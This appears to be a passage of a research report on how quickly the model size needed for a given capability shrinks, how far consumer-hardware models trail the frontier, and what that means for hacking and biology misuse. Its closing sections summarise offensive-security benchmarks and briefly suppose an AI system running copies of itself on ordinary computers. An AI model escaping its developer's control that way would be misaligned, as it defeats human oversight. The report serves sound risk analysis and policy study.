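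*Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) has a similar name to the densing law but measures how well 12 models of different sizes judge security-related material, using 1,000 examples from code, network traffic, system logs and AI agent records. Scores rose with size up to an intermediate point and then declined. The proposed reason is that a larger model is better at guessing what a damaged or manipulated input should have looked like, and so misses the anomaly that reveals an attack.

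Twelve models are few for locating a peak, and Tan and colleagues assume the formula that predicts one rather than deriving it. The test also covers only recognizing attacks, so it doesn't show whether a small model can find or exploit a vulnerability. It includes no trend over time, so it can't be used to calculate a halving time.

### How quickly the required size halves

The table lists the estimates that can be used to calculate how long model size takes to halve at fixed capability. The last column shows how long a sixteenfold reduction would take at that rate, assuming device memory stays the same.

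| Evidence | Halving time | Sixteenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Gemma 2 27B, if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters | 2.5 months | 10 months |
| Mistral 7B to MiniCPM 2.4B | 2.8 months | 11 months |
| Densing law, 2023–2024 | 3.1 to 3.5 months | 12 to 14 months |
| MMLU trend before ChatGPT | 4.7 months | 19 months |
| Training computation, threefold to tenfold a year | 4 to 15 months | 14 months to 5 years |
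| AIMultiple's mixed index | 9 to 16 months | 3 to 5 years |
| Li's obscure facts | 35 months (14 months to never) | 12 years (5 years to never) |

Estimated halving times near three months are probably too short for skills in general. They come from the most efficient models of their time, on tests that developers knew in advance, and the GPT-4 comparison also depends on an unconfirmed size. The slowest estimates for skills include estimates of price and computation, which need not fall at the same rate as size. A halving time of four to ten months seems more plausible, and it is consistent with the earlier examples, in which size fell fourfold in a year, or halved every six months. The evidence does not establish that the size needed to store obscure facts in the model itself is shrinking at all.

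## How far consumer devices trail the frontier, and forecasts to 2030

In August 2025, the best open-weight models that fitted on one top gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Based on figures from early 2026, the gap seems to be about ten months on public tests and is probably longer on private tests and long tasks. Forecasts to 2030 depend mostly on how fast the model size needed for a given capability falls. If it halves every six months, a gaming card could run a model that matches Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of 2026, by mid-2029. If it halves once a year, that would take until 2032.

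### One gaming card against the frontier

The 6-to-12-month range comes from Epoch AI, which compared the best models of any kind with the best open-weight models that fit on a single NVIDIA gaming card. For each of four measures, it fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time and calculated the average gap between the two lines in months.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
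| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena rating | 12.4 months |

The first three results are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index, a composite score from a company that tests models, includes MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The LMArena figure is an average over a period when the gap was shrinking, with models for gaming cards gaining 125 rating points a year and frontier models gaining 80. In July 2025 a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a rating of 1,382, less than eight months after the release of OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to exceed that rating.

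Epoch AI set the limit on model size at 28 billion parameters when the 24 GB RTX 4090 was the top card, and raised it to 40 billion when the 32 GB RTX 5090 replaced it. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, 2 GiB for software and a 6.6 GiB key-value cache for 8,000 tokens (a GiB, or binary gigabyte, is 7% larger than a GB). Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens, which would take a 15 GiB cache by the same estimate and leave room for only 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. But these cache figures are high for current designs. By the earlier estimate for a 30-billion-parameter model, 20,000 tokens take 1.3 to 3.3 GB of cache at 8 bits, so the 40-billion limit is realistic even for long answers.

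The study covers only gaming cards, but its data include models small enough for other devices. The table lists one strong model for each kind of device and the number of months since a frontier model first scored at least as well.

| Device | Model | Released | Lag on GPQA Diamond | Lag on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB gaming card | LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 7.3 months | 7.3 months |
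| 16 GB laptop | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen3 8B | May 2025 | 8.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 8 GB phone | Tencent's Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 10.7 months | 17 months or more |

Smaller devices lag further behind the frontier, but the size of a phone's lag depends heavily on the test. Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49%, but 52% on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o scored 74%. Microsoft's Phi 4, with 15 billion parameters, also beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, yet LMArena voters rated it slightly below the GPT-4 of June 2023. Epoch AI suspects that developers tune small models to particular benchmarks, which could explain these uneven results.

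### What the memory limit adds

Part of the gap has nothing to do with memory, because open-weight models of any size trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured this lag in October 2025 with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found an average of three months since January 2023. When it repeated the measurement for January to May 2026, the lag was four months.

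The 2026 figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. An open model could therefore count as matching a closed one even if it scored somewhat lower. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

Subtracting 3 months from the 6-to-12-month lag for gaming cards suggests that the memory limit adds 3 to 9 months, but the two studies used different tests and methods. Following a single ECI level gives a cleaner comparison.

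| Stage | Model | Total parameters | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | OpenAI's o3 | not public | April 2025 | 147.3 |
| Open, any size | Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| Fits on a 32 GB card | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 billion | February 2026 | 144.9 |

An open model came close to o3 after three months, and one that fits on a gaming card did so seven months later. The number of parameters fell by a factor of 6.7 in those seven months, or by half every 2.6 months, which is faster than the densing law predicts.

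The scores are too uncertain to estimate the lag precisely. The interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141 to 151, or from about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) to slightly above GPT-5 (August 2025), so the total lag could be anywhere from under seven months to thirteen months. Epoch AI also tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy on a gaming card may score slightly lower.

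The lag of open models also varies from one release to the next. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind the closed frontier in December 2024, the widest gap on record, and DeepSeek V4-Pro only 2.2 months behind in 2026. The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. In SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, DeepSeek V3 scores 94.1 on a composite of four tests and GPT-4o scores 95.5. GPT-4o had come out seven months earlier, so DeepSeek V3 was seven months behind by that measure.

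### Private tests and long tasks

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. It sets score thresholds, usually five points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The best open models are now 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Both gaps were smallest when R1 came out and have grown since.

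Several flaws in the data could exaggerate the gap on private tests. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes has subtle faults. Closed models also take more tests, so they have more chances of a lucky score. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath. Even so, the analysts suspect that the gap on real work is larger than on any benchmark, because the big companies that make closed models have more varied training data and more feedback from business customers.

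If the memory limit adds seven months to the lag on private tests, as it did on the ECI, a gaming card trails the frontier by 15 to 17 months on those tests. This is a rough guess, and the true figure is higher if developers tune small models to public tests more heavily than they tune large ones.

The most useful data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to these data and finds open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 handled tasks of about 12 hours, 1.74 times the length Mozilla infers for open models. Task length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about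 11 months, although the gap across the 17 benchmarks has been growing.

Direct measurements of open models are rare, and one of them suggests a longer lag than Mozilla's figure. A commenter on *how far behind are open models* cites METR's November 2025 result for Kimi K2, a task length of 58 minutes. That was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier.

The gap between small models and the frontier looks wide on long tasks, though the evidence there is even thinner. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best model that ran on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that ran on one GPU scored 23 points below. Laguna XS.2, a 33-billion-parameter coding model from Poolside, needs about 36 GB of memory. It solved 68% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, according to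 chetantekur (2026) in *The Model Interface Edge Weekly*. It scored 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests longer work at a computer's command line.

Large models do much better on the next version of that test, Terminal-Bench 2.1. UC Today, reporting Mozilla's findings, gives 83% for GPT-5.5 and 68% for the best open model. By September, Kimi K3 had reached 88.3%, half a point behind OpenAI's best. That single release of a very large model nearly closed the gap between open and closed models on this test, though developers ran most of these tests themselves. The small models' scores are from version 2.0 and so are not strictly comparable, but the change of version can't easily explain a difference of nearly 60 points.

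One user's account of day-to-day work gives a more favourable picture of small models. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, tonisagrista describes running two Qwen3.6 models partly on a graphics card and partly in main memory. The conventional 27-billion-parameter model managed 4.5 tokens per second, too slow for regular use, while the 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts reached 35 to 40. tonisagrista judged that both had less knowledge than models with nearly a trillion parameters, but came "very close" to them with the right tools. The work was of a kind that suits small models, and a human checked it.

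### Projecting when a model will fit

The lag formula from the first section is easier to use when written in doublings:

**years to fit = log₂(footprint ÷ usable device memory) ÷ (density doublings per year + device-memory doublings per year)**

Kimi K3's weights take 1.4 TB at 4 bits. If a 32 GB gaming card has 24 GB left for weights, the footprint has to shrink 58-fold to fit, which is 5.9 halvings. If device memory stays flat, this would take 20 months at the densing law's rate of 3.5 months per halving, or nearly six years at 12 months per halving. Fitting the weights on a phone with 4 GB free would take 8.5 halvings.

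The table measures time from the release of K3's weights in July 2026 and holds device memory constant. The desktop has 128 GB of unified memory with 110 GB free, and the laptop has 16 GB with 11 GB free.

| Device | Room for weights | Halvings needed | Halving every 3.5 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-memory desktop | 110 GB | 3.7 | August 2027 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
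| 32 GB gaming card | 24 GB | 5.9 | April 2028 | July 2029 | June 2032 |
| 16 GB laptop | 11 GB | 7.0 | August 2028 | January 2030 | July 2033 |
| Phone | 4 GB | 8.5 | January 2029 | October 2030 | January 2035 |

The previous section's halving time of four to ten months for skills in general implies that K3's capability will reach a gaming card between July 2028 and June 2031. The lag behind the closed frontier is longer, because K3 itself trails that frontier by a few months on public tests.

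Growth in device memory changes these dates much only when density rises slowly. If device memory doubles every five years, the gaming card gets there three months sooner with six-month halvings and a year sooner with twelve-month halvings. If density did not rise at all and device memory doubled every four years, the card would take more than 23 years. Recent progress on fixed hardware has come entirely from the models. In *The LLM Time Machine*, jhammant tested successive open models on one 128 GB MacBook Pro. Between September 2024 and April 2026, the size of the best model fell from 72 to 27 billion parameters, while the top model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 71 to 86 and its speed from 8 to 22 tokens per second.

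Starting from the largest model can make the projection too pessimistic, because the first model to reach a capability is rarely the smallest that could have it. In April 2026, two open models with almost the same score on the Artificial Analysis index came out two days apart, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47 with 284 billion parameters and took up 81 GB even after heavy compression. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and took up 15 GB. A projection from the DeepSeek model would have predicted a wait of several months for a capability that, at least by that index, already fitted on a gaming card.

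Growth at the frontier lengthens the lag by one halving time for each doubling of the starting size. The model that matched o3 in July 2025 had 235 billion parameters and needed only 2.3 halvings to fit in 24 GB, while K3 needs 5.9. *claude mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a LessWrong post, assumes that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, a size Anthropic has not confirmed. It predicts that companies will be able to serve models of 30 to 70 trillion as efficiently once NVIDIA's Kyber racks arrive in 2028 or 2029. With six-month halvings, a capability that needed 10 trillion parameters would take 11 months longer than K3's to reach a given device, and one that needed 70 trillion would take 28 months longer.

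Turned around, the formula gives the size of the July 2026 model that a gaming card could match at the end of 2030:

| Halving time | Equivalent July 2026 model |
|---|---|
| 3.5 months (densing law) | 1,700 trillion parameters |
| 6 months | 22 trillion |
| 12 months | 1 trillion |
| 35 months (Li's obscure facts) | 140 billion |

The first row is hard to believe because it implies that 24 GB of weights could match a model 600 times the size of Kimi K3. The densing law describes two years in which developers of small models had many easy improvements to make, including more and cleaner training data. It can't hold until 2030 unless such improvements keep coming at the same rate. A six-month halving time is therefore a safer basis for forecasts to 2030 than 3.5 months, though 3.5 months fits recent data better.

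### Three trajectories

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a presentation for the World Bank by Neil Thompson, who directs a research group on the future of technology at MIT, contrasts two possible worlds. Advanced capabilities could stay in big models controlled by a few companies or countries, or they could reach small models too and spread widely. In the second world, small models that run on consumer hardware could catch up quickly or slowly.

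**The size needed falls fast.** On this path, the number of parameters a capability requires halves every three to four months. K3's capability reaches a gaming card in the first half of 2028 and a phone by the first half of 2029, and device memory hardly matters. The ECI comparison and the densing law both support this path, but they rely mainly on public benchmarks. Small models scoring within about a year of the frontier on private tests would be much better evidence.

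**The size needed falls slowly and memory stays expensive.** In this scenario, the model size needed for a given capability halves about once a year, and expensive DRAM keeps device memory flat until 2029. If device memory then doubles every five years, a gaming card matches K3 in late 2031 and a phone does in early 2034. Until then, people who want that capability at home have to buy more memory. A 512 GB Mac Studio with 480 GB free could match K3 in early 2028, because the size needed has to halve only 1.5 times to fit, but the machine costs $22,299. This scenario would look more likely if small models improved slowly for a prolonged period, with each generation adding only a few points at the same size.

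Small models keep improving on reasoning tests, but the abilities people most need still require many parameters. Recall of obscure facts is the clearest example. At Li's halving time of 35 months, a model with K3's factual knowledge would take 17 years to shrink enough to fit on a gaming card, or ten years if device memory also doubled every four years. Long tasks may also require large models if they depend on knowledge that a model can't easily look up.

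Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts large gaps between open and closed models as the best systems move into longer and more specialised work, such as law and health care. Training data for this work are not on the public web, so open developers can't replicate these skills as easily as they replicated coding. Mozilla already reports such gaps. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. On professional tasks graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points.

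Neither result shows that size is the cause. V4-Pro and K3 are among the largest open models, so both probably trail for other reasons, such as a lack of training data. A lack of data delays open models of all sizes, but only until a developer obtains the data or distils the skill from a closed model, whereas a dependence on size would last. Training a large and a small model on the same data would help distinguish the two causes by showing which skills only the large one acquires.

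Each of the three trajectories could apply to different capabilities. So far, competition mathematics has followed the first and recall of obscure facts has followed the third. Long agentic tasks could still follow any of them.

### Published forecasts

Two forecasters have predicted when consumer hardware will run models as capable as specific frontier models. In a mid-2026 talk, written up in AI Engineer's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Ahmad Osman, founder of the local-AI company Osmantic, said he expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, Z.ai's 744-billion-parameter model, within about 18 months. The blogger solresol wrote in July 2026 that a model as capable as Mythos should run on a consumer GPU in 2028, or 2029 at the latest, and that ordinary office computers should match Claude Fable 5 in the autumn of 2029.

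The projection formula gives the halving time that each forecast requires. For GLM-5.2, the table uses Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. For Mythos, it uses the presumed 10 trillion parameters and a gaming card with 24 GB free. For Fable 5, it uses Li's 90% band of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion parameters and a 16 GB computer with 11 GB free.

| Forecast | Halvings needed | Time allowed | Required halving time |
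|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 on an RTX 5090, late 2027 | 4.2 | 18 months | 4.3 months |
| Mythos on a consumer GPU, 2028 | 7.7 | 18 to 30 months | 2.3 to 3.9 months |
| Mythos on a consumer GPU, 2029 | 7.7 | 30 to 41 months | 3.9 to 5.4 months |
| Fable 5 on office computers, autumn 2029 | 5.6 to 9.0 | about 39 months | 4.3 to 6.9 months |

Osman calls his forecast conservative, and it is at the rate given by the densing law, which he relies on, since 4.2 halvings would take only 15 months. The published version of the law that he cites covers 51 open base models. If each halving takes six months instead, the date moves to mid-2028, and if each takes ten months, it moves to the end of 2029.

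His example suggests a pace near the middle of that range. He says that Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models of early 2026 surpass Llama 3.1 405B, which came out about 21 months earlier. The parameter count therefore halved 3.9 times, or once every 5.4 months. The true halving time may be shorter, because a model as small as Qwen's may have matched Llama before these models surpassed it.

Osman's date looks late compared with measured lags. yaroslavvb rates GLM-5.2 about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier, so Osman is predicting that a gaming card will match GPT-5.4 after about 21 months. The card's lag on the ECI was ten months, and at that lag it would reach GPT-5.4's level in early 2027. The difference arises because GLM-5.2 is three times the size of the open model that first matched o3, and because the ten-month lag was measured on public benchmarks.

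Osman names no test for his forecast, so nobody can settle whether it has come true. He says an earlier prediction came true within months, that a single workstation card would run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, but he gives no benchmark for that either. The choice of test could decide the outcome. Osman says Qwen3.6 27B beats the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. It does on some coding tests, but the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

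The date would be earlier if "on a single RTX 5090" allowed part of the model to sit in the PC's main memory. A sparse model with 80 billion parameters could keep most of its experts there, which would save one halving, or about four to six months. The date would be later if the model also had to match GLM-5.2's context length of up to a million tokens, because few models that fill most of a 32 GB card leave enough room for a cache of that length.

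solresol arrives at the dates by adding stages. Open-weight models follow the frontier by 4 to 8 months, consumer GPUs follow open models by 10 to 20, and ordinary office computers follow consumer GPUs by 12. The total is 14 to 28 months for a gaming PC and 26 to 40 for an office computer. The post opens with a link to the blogger's own poor record as a forecaster, and part of the evidence is weak. It cites Gemma 4 31B, of April 2026, as better than GPT-4o, which would suggest a lag of nearly two years. In Epoch AI's data, though, Gemma 3 27B had already passed GPT-4o's LMArena rating in March 2025, after ten months. The stages are too long for public tests, but the lower end is close to the 15 to 17 months estimated above for private ones.

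The Mythos date is the harder of solresol's two forecasts to meet. Arrival in 2028 requires halvings at the densing law's pace or faster, unless Mythos is much smaller than presumed. If it has 3 trillion parameters, it would need only six halvings, and one every five months would be enough to get there by the end of 2028. The Fable 5 date is within the plausible range for skills, but it assumes that office computers keep their present memory. If manufacturers return to 8 GB laptops, with about 3 GB free for a model, the same capability would need 1.9 more halvings. At six months each, these would move the forecast from autumn 2029 to autumn 2030.

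## What each trajectory means for keeping dangerous capability in data centers

The best open-weight models of 2026 trail the closed frontier at hacking by about four to seven months. They are far too large for a gaming card, but a company or a criminal group can rent a server that runs them. Models small enough for one card can carry out single steps of an attack or a code review, usually after a person or a larger model has worked out where to look. The memory limit therefore delays casual misuse and would hinder an AI system that tried to run copies of itself on ordinary computers, but it does little to stop anyone who can afford to rent a server.

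### How a capability gets out

To use a dangerous capability outside the developer's control, someone needs the weights of a model that has it, a device with enough memory to hold the model, and enough speed to do harm. Memory affects only whether the model fits and how fast it runs.

Dangerous capability leaves the data center if the developer releases the weights, someone steals them, or someone imitates the model through distillation. A release is permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that anyone can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run them without monitoring. Theft has the same result, and the size of the file delays a thief only slightly. At one gigabit per second, Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of 4-bit weights would take about three hours to copy.

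Training a model to imitate a closed one, known as distillation, requires only the closed model's answers, but the copy may lack the most dangerous skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is much weaker at exploiting software flaws than the leading US models. This is plausible because distillation passes on only what appears in the closed model's answers, and a model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples of them.

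How much speed an attacker needs depends on the harm. AISI allowed models 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short hacking task and 100 million for an attack on a whole simulated network. At the 0.6 tokens per second that a laptop reached with Kimi K3 stored on disk, using the full budget would take 48 days for the short task and more than five years for the network attack. A 35-billion-parameter model running at 40 tokens per second would need 17 hours for the first and 29 days for the second. These times are probably overestimates, because an agent's token count usually includes text it rereads at every step, and a key-value cache avoids most of the work of processing that text again. Answering a question takes far fewer tokens, so someone who wants advice could leave even a very slow model running overnight.

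### How far open models trail at hacking

AISI's short tasks range from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need ten years of experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 of them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The Last Ones is a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier even when it came out.

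Other measurements give similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. *Import AI 452*, a newsletter reposted by 4o4 AI, describes a study that timed ten security professionals on hacking tasks and compared models by the length of task they could complete. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using a hacking-only version of its capabilities index.

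| Measurement | Open model | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Task-length study | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These lags are close to the four months that Epoch AI found for general capability in 2026. AISI's earlier internal tests had put open models 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. However, the comparison with Opus 4.6 predates some of the biggest jumps AISI has seen, which came in April 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

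Results since then suggest that open models have not caught up with that jump. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement in August was January or February 2026. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was much steadier than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but had no verified success on Irregular's hardest set. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 also placed it below closed models that were already public, such as Opus 4.8.

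The gap is smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench. The figures appear to come from Z.ai, and Fable 5 may have lost points by refusing tasks, since Anthropic restricts what it will do in cybersecurity.

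GLM-5.3 also shows that a model's hacking skill can rise without any growth in its memory footprint. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from general text. Anyone with enough memory to hold GLM-5.2 in June could therefore hold GLM-5.3 in August.

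### What models for one graphics card can do

Small models do better on hacking tests when someone has done more of the work for them. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, a company that sells AI bug-hunting, took flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview and gave small, cheap models only the relevant code and some context. *Beyond Fable*, by Karsten Nohl of the security group Allurity, compares code reviews of two web applications by cloud models and by models on a 32 GB MacBook. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) gave six local models 100 attempts at each of eight attacks on Juice Shop, a practice website that is insecure by design.

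| Test | Models that fit on one card | Help they received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, FreeBSD flaw | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B | The faulty function and a description of its role | All three found the flaw |
| Fort, OpenBSD flaw | The same three | The relevant code | None worked out the full flaw |
| Nohl, code review | Qwen3.6 35B | Six small tasks with exact file paths, written by a Claude model | 49 and 34 reported problems, against 43 and 26 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
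| McGrath, practice website | Five models of 24 to 32 billion parameters | From a bare goal to step-by-step instructions | Up to 98.5% on single-step attacks, weak on attacks with several steps |

The models' success rate in Fort's test on the FreeBSD flaw looks less impressive after a follow-up. When he gave them the repaired version of the function, gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in all three attempts and Qwen3 32B in one of three. A model that reports flaws in sound code isn't much use for searching a large program, because someone has to check every report. The smallest model that got both versions right each time was gpt-oss-120b, whose weights take 60 GB at 4 bits and so need a high-memory desktop.

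The security company Semgrep tested the harder task of finding the flaw in a whole file. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models each made eight attempts at each of the two flaws, and only three of the 80 attempts named the right function as the main problem. When given only the faulty FreeBSD function, the three closed models found the flaw every time and the open Qwen 3.6-plus found it seven times out of eight. The open models tested were too large for a gaming card, so small ones would probably do no better on whole files. Semgrep also argues that AISLE's prompts gave away how the flaw worked.

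Nohl's counts are raw totals, and he says that equal counts don't mean equal ability. The division of labour in his test is more informative. Claude wrote the small tasks from a list of files and the structure of the application, without seeing the source code, and the local model then finished each review in under 90 minutes with no human correction. Fable 5 did this planning without refusing, despite its restrictions on hacking. The reviews were done for the software's owners, but they show that a small model can use a cloud model for planning while the cloud model's operator sees only part of the job.

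McGrath's scores could be too low because he gave the models only two tools with minimal descriptions, and he treats the results as a lower bound. They could also be too high because all six models already knew the practice website from their training. He dropped three smaller models, with 3, 14 and roughly 20 billion parameters, because they could not call tools reliably. Models of those sizes would suit a phone or a 16 GB laptop.

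Tests of small models in more realistic intrusions are rarer. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier open models did poorly at gaining administrator rights on a Linux machine, even with human guidance. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) studies a small, unmodified model that makes its decisions on the compromised computer. No result in the table comes from a one-card model working alone through an attack as long as AISI's 32-step one.

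### Skills, facts and biology

How easily a dangerous capability fits into a smaller model depends on how much of it is procedure and how much is recall of rare facts, which take up parameters however well a developer trains the model. Li regularly asks new models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges, and by April 2026 several models could list real ones from successive years. Listing the names requires stored facts, but solving a challenge is mostly a procedure of reading code, forming a guess, testing it and trying again. An attacker can get much of the missing information from the target's code, error messages and documentation. Hacking ability should therefore fit well into smaller models, though the ability to attack unusual industrial equipment with little public documentation would be harder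 to fit.

Biology probably depends more on facts, but the evidence is thin. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first matched its baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. The report doesn't measure how long open models take to reach the same level, and AISI warns against generalizing its hacking results to other fields. The nearest substitute is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which a model that runs on one gaming card lagged the frontier by about seven months. However, GPQA Diamond doesn't test whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

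Open models have weaker safeguards in biology too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models in the comparison.

A small model could also specialise. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters after 100 passes over the data, and that capacity grows in proportion to model size. By that estimate, a field with a thousandth as many facts would take a billion parameters, or 0.5 GB at 4 bits. A specialised model can't supply the practical skill that experienced laboratory workers have but rarely write down, and this limits large models too.

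### Whether the delay helps

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that better efficiency lets people with few resources reach capabilities that used to be expensive, and also lets the developers with the most resources go further. If the computation needed for any given result falls tenfold, a small laboratory can do what used to take ten times its budget, but a company with a thousand times the laboratory's budget also gets ten times as much from its money. Large developers therefore encounter new dangerous capabilities first and have time to warn others before those capabilities spread.

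Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, bases a policy on that interval. She calls it an adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a capability, usually at high cost, and its wide availability (*Helen Toner*, The Cognitive Revolution). In her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using this time to build defenses is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop the spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi, Heim and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. They want societies to reduce the harm that a given amount of spread would cause.

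Anthropic created this kind of buffer with Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave a consortium limited access to the model, along with up to $100 million in usage credits, to find and repair flaws in important software. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would have matched Mythos between August and November. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from that summer, seem to have been weaker than Mythos at exploits, so defenders probably had longer.

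Critics object that some harms have a fixed threshold. A capability that is enough to cause a disaster is still enough when it reaches a small device, even if large developers have moved far ahead by then. Their lead can then help us estimate when the danger will arrive, but it doesn't remove the danger. A reader of Toner's essay added that if the world allows a capability to spread, it might be unable to reverse course.

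The objection is strongest where defenders cannot raise the threshold. Software defenders can raise it by repairing flaws, because a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker whatever model the attacker has, and a defender with a newer model can look for flaws first. Small models can help too. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE combines proprietary models with open ones that it has trained further. But many organisations install repairs slowly or never. In biology, a person's vulnerability to a disease stays the same, and vaccines, better ventilation and checks on orders of genetic material take years to put in place. A six-month buffer may be enough to repair a browser but not to prepare for a new pathogen.

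Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. However, the polls were only three months apart and covered individuals, while attackers may target companies and governments. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

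### Misuse by people

GLM-5.3 is the natural starting point for projecting when strong hacking ability reaches home computers. Like its predecessor, it has 744 billion parameters, which take up 372 GB at 4 bits each. The table uses the same formula and free memory for each device as before. It counts from the announcement on 14 August 2026 and assumes device memory stays constant.

| Device | Halvings needed | Halving every 3.5 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
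|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB gaming card | 4.0 | October 2027 | August 2028 | July 2030 |
| 16 GB laptop | 5.1 | February 2028 | February 2029 | September 2031 |
| Phone | 6.5 | July 2028 | November 2029 | February 2033 |

GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the closed frontier, so a gaming card would trail that frontier by 20 to 54 months. That range probably overstates the lag for short tasks. The ten-month lag measured on general tests would put the February 2026 frontier on a gaming card by December 2026, but that measurement does not cover long attacks.

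If the model size needed for a given capability falls fast, defenders have a little over a year after the release of a large open model before gaming PCs can run models with the same capabilities. After that, anyone with a suitable graphics card could exploit any flaw left unfixed, and no company could cut off their access. If the size falls slowly and memory stays expensive, defenders have about four years. Far fewer people could misuse the model in the meantime, but they would include the best-funded attackers.

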